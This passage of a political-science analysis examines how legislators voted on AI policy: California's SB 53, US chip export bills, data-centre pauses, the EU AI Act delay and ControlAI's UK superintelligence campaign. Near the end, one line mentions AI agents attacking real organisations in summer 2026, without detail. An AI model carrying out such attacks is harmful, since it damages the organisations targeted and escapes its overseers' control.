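These sponsors are too few to show how either party would vote, but they suggest that party predicts positions on liability less well than positions on regulation in general. A populist Republican can support lawsuits because they restrain large companies without creating a new agency, and a business-friendly Democrat can support limiting lawsuits if developers accept outside checks in return.

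Votes on a bill that combines model inspections with limits on lawsuits against developers are particularly hard to interpret. Legislators might vote for SB 813 because they want models inspected or because they want fewer suits against developers. Even a bill about auditors may not require an audit. AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors, and a legislator could support that without wanting to make any developer hire one.

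### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Party and ideology are the predictors with the strongest statistical support, though most of that evidence comes from consumer-protection bills before 2023. The SB 53 vote is consistent with party mattering, but party can't explain why some Assembly Republicans voted yes, some voted no and some didn't vote. Ideology might explain some of that split, but it doesn't help explain the Assembly Democrats' votes, because none of them voted no.

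The effect of a district's economy on its legislator's votes is still unknown. Parinandi and colleagues found that states with larger economies were somewhat more likely to adopt AI laws, but this state-level finding does not show whether a legislator with many technology workers in her district votes differently from her colleagues. Testing that would require employment figures for each district and a vote that split her party.

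The effect of company endorsements is also hard to separate from other causes. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, four days before the Assembly vote. The endorsement may have reassured some Democrats that the industry could accept the bill, but eight senators still voted no. By then, legislators had also removed the audits from the bill, so members who supported it could have been responding to that change rather than to the endorsement.

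The number of Assembly members voting no fell from 16 on SB 1047 to 7 on SB 53. The change in the bill's design better explains this drop, since SB 53 required less of companies and exposed them to less legal uncertainty. But between the two votes, an election had also changed the Assembly's membership, and the governor's position had become clearer.

The governor probably had the most influence on what legislators were voting on, since SB 53 followed his veto of SB 1047 and his expert group's report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its September 2025 analysis of SB 53 with the veto and the group's work. Its analysis of the earlier bill, *SB 1047* (2024), had opened with AI company employees warning about human extinction. The change doesn't prove that any member voted differently, but the committee clearly expected its readers to care about what the governor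 wanted.

Newsom's expected veto could also have made voting for SB 1047 in 2024 less politically risky. A Democrat who doubted the bill could support it to please its advocates and leave Newsom to stop it. The 48 yes votes may therefore overstate how many members wanted the bill to become law.

Donations are the least tested explanation. The AI super PACs can't account for the votes on SB 1047, because Leading the Future launched a year later. It had existed for only a few weeks when SB 53 passed, though technology companies had been lobbying and contributing in California for much longer. A study of those contributions would face the problem of reverse causation, as other research on money and votes does. All 55 Assembly Democrats who voted on the final bill voted yes, so a study that counted only yes and no votes would find no effect among them, even if donors had helped to remove the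 audits.

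## Votes on chips and data centres

A legislator's view on AI safety duties does not reliably predict their view on chips and data centres. Speaker Mike Johnson, for example, fought for a freeze on state AI laws in 2025 and backed limits on chip sales to China in 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul got New York's frontier AI law weakened, then became the first governor to halt construction of large data centres statewide.

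### Four chip bills

For years the United States has limited China's access to Nvidia's advanced AI chips so that the Chinese military can't benefit from them. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The US government would get 25 percent of the proceeds. Members of both parties thought this was a mistake, and they had several bills to choose from:

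| Bill | Leading backer | What it would do | Progress by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIN AI Act | Senator Jim Banks, Indiana Republican | Give American companies first call on advanced chips | Removed from the 2025 defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Representative Mike Lawler, New York Republican | Let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted chips | Passed the House, then went to a Senate committee |
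| AI OVERWATCH Act | Representative Brian Mast, Florida Republican | Restrict top chips and give Congress a say in export licences | Passed a House committee; cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Representative John Moolenaar, Michigan Republican | Require a way to locate exported chips | Passed a House committee; cleared for the 2026 defence bill |

The most informative vote was on the Remote Access Security Act. Export rules cover chips that cross a border, but a Chinese company can also rent time on a chip in, say, a Malaysian data centre. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved Lawler's bill 51–0, according to his press release on Capitol Releases. The full House passed it 369–22 on 12 January 2026, according to the official record on GovInfo.

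All 22 votes against Lawler's bill came from Republicans, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). About 190 Republicans voted on each of the next two bills that day, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026). If as many voted on Lawler's bill, about 88 percent of them supported it, and the index of party difference, U, was about 0.12, compared with 0.64 when California's Assembly passed SB 53. Republican opposition to Lawler's bill was low for that day, since more than 40 Republicans opposed each of the other two bills, both on foreign trade.

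### Republicans against the White House

The AI OVERWATCH Act was a harder test of loyalty because the White House openly opposed it. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement from a hawkish foreign-policy group, names six original cosponsors besides Mast, all Republicans. BillTrack50's list later included Democrats such as Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, as well as Republican Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

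The bill set two thresholds for chip performance. Above the lower one, an exporter would need a licence, and above the higher one, it couldn't sell to China at all. The Commerce Department would have to tell Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block one by enacting a joint resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to block a sale he was determined to allow.

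David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a social media post claiming that the bill would handicap Trump and that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind it. Mast answered that his bill continued Trump's own limits on the best chips. He wrote that Sacks was free to recommend H200 sales to China, but "I advise the opposite." The committee then approved the bill 42 to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). MS NOW's opinion piece *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* says that right-wing influencers had also pressured Republicans.

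In Utah, a one-sentence letter from the White House was enough to stall a safety bill a month later. China hawks are harder to sway, probably because they held their position long before Trump approved the H200 sales and can defend it as loyalty to his earlier policy. Support may also be higher on the Foreign Affairs Committee than among Republicans generally, since the committee attracts members who care about China.

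The White House had more success when it tried to influence which measures reached the floor. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's campaign to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill, although the provision had supporters in both parties. The AI OVERWATCH Act then made little progress after its committee vote. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House passed its version of the 2026 defence bill without comparable limits. White House opposition or a crowded election-year calendar could explain the delay. Either way, most House Republicans never had to choose between Mast and the president in a recorded vote on Mast's bill.

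### Nvidia and its customers

Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. He is not neutral, but nobody disputes that the company opposed the bill. Huang called it "detrimental" to the United States in late 2025. At a Senate hearing a year later, he said the best chips should go to American companies and that he didn't recall calling the bill detrimental.

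The sums at stake are far larger than $5 million. Some analysts thought H200 sales to China could bring Nvidia as much as $30 billion in a year, according to MS NOW. By late 2026 the company had stopped selling H200s there. It was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, even though it had just earned $2.4 billion in three months from less advanced chips in the region.

AI laboratories and cloud companies buy chips, so their interests differ from Nvidia's. The GAIN AI Act would have given them priority over Chinese customers. The AI OVERWATCH Act exempted "trusted" American companies that ship chips abroad and keep control of them, which would suit a cloud company building data centres overseas. These provisions gave both kinds of company a reason to accept export limits, but that isn't evidence that they lobbied for the provisions. Anthropic did lobby on export controls, but its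 filings don't show what it asked for.

### The spy scandal and the defence bill

At the end of October 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive at one of Nvidia's large customers, a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She was close to Jensen Huang, who admitted an affair. Lau and colleagues report that he resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board directly.

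Leaders' positions became much clearer. On the day Huang resigned, Johnson described "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting China's access to chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). In early December Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put three measures in the defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* identifies them as the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who often attacks large companies, backed all three. The defence bill had not yet passed.

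The scandal probably affected the timing more than legislators' views. Nearly ten months earlier, the House had voted 369 to 22 on remote access, and Mast's committee had voted 42 to 2. But no leader had been willing to put chip limits into a must-pass bill.

The final terms also made it easier for Republicans to vote yes, because they could support the new ban without contradicting Trump. According to Eastland, it covers chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation ahead of the H200, and Trump has repeatedly said China shouldn't have Blackwells. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues described the one in a November draft as permanent, so negotiators may have softened it.

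Companies won other concessions. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have stopped the Dutch firm ASML from servicing some of the machines it had already sold to Chinese chipmakers. The new text requires ASML to get American permission to service them. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but that week Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud customers to use its own tracking software.

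The administration also acted on remote access without waiting for the Senate. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. Some operators also need a licence to serve these customers with chips they already have.

### Data centres and their neighbours

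Opposition to data centres usually starts with a particular site. Residents worry about power bills, water, noise and how few permanent jobs the buildings bring. Clayton Tucker, a Democrat who won the race for Texas agriculture commissioner, said ranchers everywhere he went feared for their dwindling water supplies. About three-quarters of voters opposed a new data centre in their community, according to an Associated Press poll reported in KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*.

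Voters decided some of these disputes directly. Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, tracked 47 local referendums in November 2026, and restrictions won in 44 of the 45 where counting was complete. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* reports that about 67 percent of voters in Piqua, Ohio, backed a charter amendment aimed at a Meta project, and that voters also recalled the mayor and two other commissioners. Towns usually hold such votes only after residents have organised against a project, so these places were not a random sample.

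States moved more cautiously, and none of the data-centre laws they enacted in the first half of 2026 imposed a full statewide moratorium. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed her legislature's temporary ban because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *NY state pauses new large data center projects in US first*.

In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order halting discretionary permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more, unless the application was already complete. The pause lasts up to a year while officials write environmental standards. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that legislators had passed a separate bill covering data centres above 20 megawatts, which had not yet been sent to her. Her order gave opponents of data centres an immediate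 pause and left her free to negotiate over the broader bill.

Texas matters more because it has 88.4 gigawatts of planned data centres, about 23 percent of the national total. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had promoted the state as "the epicenter of AI development". In August he paused new grid approvals and state permits, and he widened the pause in September. He still lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wants a moratorium until the state passes new protections.

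An investment adviser told CBS News that Hinojosa can probably keep Abbott's pause in place without a new law (*Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*). She will need Republican votes for permanent rules, since Republicans hold the state Senate 19 to 12. She may also face a fight over the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research showing that the exemption's projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion, or roughly $100 for each Texan.

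### Agreement on bills, division on pauses

The House agreed that data centres should pay for their own electricity, passing the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3 in September 2026. Its Republican author, Gabe Evans of Colorado, was in a competitive race, and several other Republicans in tough races had recently cosponsored it, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*.

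The bill required little. State regulators would have to consider making data centres of at least 100 megawatts pay for the upgrades they need, but could decide against it (ConsumerAffairs, *House passes bill aimed at shielding consumers from data center electricity costs*). ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, said the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). The data-centre industry still objected to late changes to the bill.

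Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, thought that asking states to consider the idea wasn't enough. He cosponsored a permitting law with a firmer requirement, which Trump signed on 3 December. Federal regulators will require new data centres to have a plan to pay for the extra electricity demand or build their own power supply, which protects people who pay electricity bills. Neenan (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* that the law also makes it harder for opponents to challenge construction in court.

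The parties disagree more about pauses. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) classified the public positions of 393 winners of congressional races. Twenty-three percent of the Democrats supported a ban or moratorium at some level of government, compared with 3 percent of the Republicans. Among winners of governors' races, the shares were 50 percent and 8 percent.

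Electoral competition can override those party differences. David Crowley, the Democrat who won Wisconsin's governorship, first opposed a moratorium but changed his mind after his Republican opponent took a harder line against data centres. The median voter theorem predicts roughly this when voters are paying attention.

### Why voters watch one and not the other

The cost of an export ban falls mainly on Nvidia and a few suppliers, while any benefit to national security is spread over the whole country. Voters can't tell from their own lives whether the Commerce Department approved a shipment to China. The department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but the licensing records became public only when Mast released them on 19 November. Export licences are therefore well within the electoral blind spot, and most of those following them are chip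 companies, China hawks and officials.

Data centres put costs on people who can see what caused them. Suppose a utility spends $240 million on upgrades for one site and recovers the money from a million households over ten years. Ignoring interest, each pays $2 a month. Few people would notice $2 by itself, but households can blame a huge new building for every increase in their bill, including those it didn't cause. They also know which council approved the building and can vote out its members.

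Candidates and groups spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centres, over three times the two AI networks' total reported spending. Yet only about a quarter of voters in the Associated Press poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, well below the share for corruption or the cost of living. People may follow a local project closely without basing their vote for Congress on it.

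### Slowing AI or protecting a town

Most data-centre limits have local aims. New York's order addresses the grid, water and pollution, and its standards will govern how developers build there. A company that can't get a permit in one state can try another, and Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, said the order would push investment out of New York. Pauses on new projects also leave the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction mostly untouched. If enough states paused new projects, they could still slow AI development by making computing power scarcer or more expensive, even if that wasn't their aim.

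Chip export controls are meant to slow AI development only in China. Many supporters of the controls want American companies to build faster, and the GAIN AI Act would have directed more chips to those companies. A safety advocate who wants less computing power everywhere can vote with these supporters on exports and still disagree with them about data centres in the United States.

Bernie Sanders's AI Data Center Moratorium Act comes closest to combining the local and national aims. Legisletter's advocacy page *AI regulation* presents the proposal as a response to AI's demands on energy, water and the climate, but Sanders has put more weight on who controls the technology. A federal pause would stop companies from moving to another state to build, though they could still build abroad. The bill has little chance in the next Congress. In Data Center Watch's preliminary count, 57 winners of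 House races supported a ban or moratorium of any kind. Even if all of them supported a federal moratorium, the bill would be 161 votes short of a majority.

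## Legislatures where parties control nominations

AI donors could campaign against Alex Bores because Democratic voters chose their party's nominee in a primary and super PACs could legally spend unlimited amounts to influence them. Neither condition holds in elections to the European Parliament or the British House of Commons. If these conditions explain why American groups concentrate on candidates, groups in Europe probably concentrate on the people who control the parties and the text of bills.

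### How the European Parliament settles a position

Each country in the European Union elects its own members of the European Parliament (MEPs) by proportional representation, from lists that national parties draw up. In France, Germany and Spain, voters can't change the order of the names. A party that expects a quarter of the vote in Germany will win about 24 of the country's 96 seats, so its tenth candidate is safe and its fortieth has no realistic chance. In Germany, party members or their delegates vote on the order, while in France party leaders have more say. Neither country holds public primaries in which outsiders could advertise.

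Most MEPs join a political group that spans many countries, such as the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). The group hands out committee places and negotiating jobs, but it can't remove anyone from a national list. An MEP whose group and national party disagree therefore has good reason to follow the party, which controls her re-election.

In the European Parliament, a committee gives each bill to one of the political groups, which names a rapporteur to draft Parliament's changes. The other groups name shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate compromises with the rapporteur. The rapporteur then leads Parliament's team in negotiating a final text with the Council, which represents national governments, and the Commission, which proposes EU laws.

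Before the full Parliament votes, each group circulates a voting list that recommends a yes, a no or an abstention on every item. MEPs may vote hundreds of times in a week, often on bills they have never studied, so most follow the list without being threatened. A lobbyist who convinces one shadow rapporteur may influence dozens of votes.

### The AI Act and the law that delayed it

The AI Act regulates AI across the EU, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024. In June 2026 it approved a second law, part of the "digital omnibus", which postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The second law also bans apps that create fake nude images of people without their consent.

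The votes by group come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*:

| Yes–no–abstained | AI Act, 2024 | Delay, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 153–1–4 | 167–0–1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 129–0–1 | 114–4–11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 80–2–7 | 57–0–11 |
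| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58–6–0 | 35–2–9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 38–8–13 | 13–0–62 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right, dissolved 2024) | 41–1–11 | |
| Patriots for Europe (far right, formed 2024) | | 20–6–51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right, formed 2024) | | 0–0–22 |
| The Left | 4–21–4 | 8–31–2 |
| No group | 20–7–9 | 9–14–5 |
| **Total** | **523–46–49** | **423–57–174** |

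With so many abstentions, an index based only on yes and no votes would mislead. Researchers who study the European Parliament often use an agreement index instead:

A = (L − ½(T − L)) / T

T is the number of a group's members who took part, and L is the number who made the most common choice. A is 1 if they all made the same choice and 0 if they divided equally among yes, no and abstention. Between the two votes, A rose from 0.95 to 0.99 for the EPP and fell from 0.99 to 0.83 for the Socialists. It rose from 0.47 to 0.74 for the ECR, because most of its members abstained in the second vote. An election in 2024 changed the membership, so these changes in A don't show the same people changing their minds.

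France shows how national politics can lead MEPs to vote differently from their groups. Only 7 of the 73 French MEPs who took part supported the delay, and 57 abstained. Many of them belong to the National Rally, which sits with the Patriots, so they may have followed their group. But *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that French members of Renew and the Socialists also largely abstained, while 84 percent of Renew and 88 percent of the Socialists overall voted yes.

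The groups' votes didn't always match their stated views either. Renew, the ECR and both far-right groups thought the 2026 law didn't simplify the rules enough, while the Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the AI Act, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Most of Renew and most of the Greens still voted for the law. The Greens welcomed its ban on nudifying apps but disliked a delay in the same package.

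MEPs never got to vote on some of the alternatives to the negotiated text. One was an ECR amendment stating that the AI Act doesn't cover research and testing before a product goes on the market. Pisonero Hernàndez, in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*, explains that such amendments would fall away if a large majority backed the negotiated text, and those amendments did fall away. The Patriots tried to have the whole deal rejected and lost 468 to 135. By agreeing among themselves first, negotiators from the larger groups in Brussels get much the same result as a Speaker who keeps a proposal off the floor in Congress.

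### Lobbying over general-purpose models

Companies and governments had their main fight over general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, long before the 2024 vote. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI and had no separate rules for these models. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. Parliament still voted in June 2023 to put duties on developers of these models.

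That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed in a joint paper that developers should follow codes of conduct instead. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, both AI developers, had campaigned against strict rules for models. Mistral's advisers included the former French digital minister Cédric O.

The December 2023 deal kept binding duties but divided them into two levels. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and summarise its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The deal also kept a role for codes of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply.

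The three governments moved the text towards the companies' position without getting all they asked for. They may have wanted to protect their own AI industries regardless of what Mistral and Aleph Alpha told them, so the result doesn't measure the companies' influence. But it does show that such pressure worked through governments, which bargained in the Council. Once they had a deal, 65 of the 73 French MEPs who took part voted for it.

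### Whips, selection and spending limits in Britain

British party leaders have stronger sanctions than the European groups do. Whips are MPs who tell their party's other MPs how to vote. An MP who rebels on an important vote can "lose the whip", or be excluded from the parliamentary party, and Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record, may then list her as an Independent. In July 2024 Labour suspended seven MPs for voting against the government over a limit on child benefits. One of them, John McDonnell, later regained the whip and now supports a ban on superintelligence.

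An MP without the whip normally can't stand for the party again. Local members usually choose the candidate, but the national party approves who may apply, and nobody can use the party's name on the ballot without its certificate. Trade unions, unlike AI companies and safety groups, hold seats on the committee that oversees Labour's selections, so the group-centred theory of parties can apply without primaries.

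Outside groups can spend little on a constituency race in the UK. At the 2024 general election, a group acting independently could spend up to £700 for or against a candidate during the formal campaign. A candidate in a city seat with 70,000 voters could spend up to £16,990 (£11,390 plus 8p per voter). The law also banned paid political advertising on television and radio. Donors could, however, give a national party as much as they liked, which gave them another reason to focus on its leaders.

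### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligent AI, appealed directly to parliamentarians. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, about three staff started without contacts in December 2024, emailed members, briefed them on the risk of human extinction and asked them to sign a public statement. The statement says superintelligence would compromise national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

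By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put the total at more than 125 in late July. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it later signed. That is a high rate, but politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the argument than those who do not.

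lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict they disclose. They say ControlAI reached 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians. That figure implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of the two Houses at Westminster, but it counts the 32 signatories who sit elsewhere. Westminster's share is closer to 6.6 percent.

ControlAI has been compared with Zero Hour, an older campaign for a climate and nature bill. Zero Hour took about five and a half years to enlist 246 parliamentarians, so ControlAI recruited roughly twice as fast. The more useful comparison may be with Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask", which got 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law. The government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign began, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. ControlAI has enlisted only about 46 MPs, and ministers haven't adopted its proposal.

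The campaign has affected what Parliament discusses. It contributed to two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 it helped Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, draft an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

MPs debated the cyber bill on 16 June and voted on three amendments, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Sobel's shutdown clause was apparently not among them. Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026) records that he had also co-sponsored an unrelated amendment on fair trials with a senior Conservative, and that the government defeated it by 246 to 162.

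In September Sobel introduced a whole bill that ControlAI had written, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. This is a very complete legislative subsidy, since Sobel supplied little more than his right to introduce the bill. It would ban AI that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would also restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build such a system.

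*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence. Former ministers are free to do this, but a serving minister who publicly opposed government policy would normally have to resign.

### Why no frontier AI bill has followed

Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but it has not introduced a bill to create them. Backbenchers can't easily legislate instead, because the government controls most of the Commons timetable. Their bills compete for time on 13 Fridays in a typical session, and opponents can often stop one by talking until time runs out. Sobel's bill had a second reading scheduled for 13 November but no government backing, so Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While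 UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much further.

A rebellion by the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement would not be enough to defeat the government. Labour won a majority of about 174 seats in 2024. If all 46 or so signatories were Labour members and voted with the opposition, the majority would fall by 92, to about 82. Not every signatory would rebel, because defying a whip has much more serious consequences for an MP than signing a general statement. They have not yet had to choose between the two in a recorded vote.

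Ministers have given several reasons for not legislating. In December 2025 the government said existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the infrastructure to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He said he therefore wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

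Narayan's legal argument is weak. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer, as saying that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but it can freely train on licensed or original material. Getty Images sued Stability AI over training, but dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Even if Britain banned training, developers could still build frontier models abroad, and most of these models already come from American companies.

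Industry has far better access to the ministers who decide policy. According to lgonza's figures, drawn from official disclosures, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Meetings don't prove influence, and ControlAI had chosen to concentrate on backbenchers. Still, the companies are meeting the ministers who can write a bill, and most of ControlAI's supporters can only ask for one.

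Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. On 30 November Burnham warned MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement through the G20, the group of major economies that Britain leads in 2027. He asked companies to be transparent but did not require it.

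Burnham's warning is close to what ControlAI had been telling politicians, and the campaign had briefed the Prime Minister's office. But he credited the government's AI Security Institute and recent talks with the heads of AI laboratories. AI agents' attacks on real organisations that summer would also have alarmed him anyway.

### Where to apply pressure

| | US Congress | European Parliament | House of Commons |
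| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks nominees | Primary voters | National parties | Local members, from people the national party approves |
| Who settles a bill's text | Committee chairs and party leaders | Group negotiators and national governments | Ministers |
| Best early target for a group | Candidates in open, safe seats | Rapporteurs, shadows and ministers at home | Ministers and party leaders |

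The large advertising campaigns of 2026 seem to depend on American rules. A company that wants lighter legal obligations in Brussels or London has little reason to attack a legislator who will follow a voting list or a whip, and in Britain it couldn't legally spend enough to try. Help with drafting, privileged access and control of the agenda don't depend on primaries, and all three appear in Europe.

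Labour's leadership elections are the closest equivalent to an American primary. MPs nominate the candidates, and if there is a contest, party members and supporters from affiliated unions choose between them. When Labour is in power, the winner becomes prime minister and decides which bills get parliamentary time. Luciana Berger, a peer who helps lead ControlAI's campaign, told Ahmed it was significant that Burnham's new AI minister would attend cabinet. Within weeks, the change of leader had given AI a higher place in government, which 125 signatures had not achieved.
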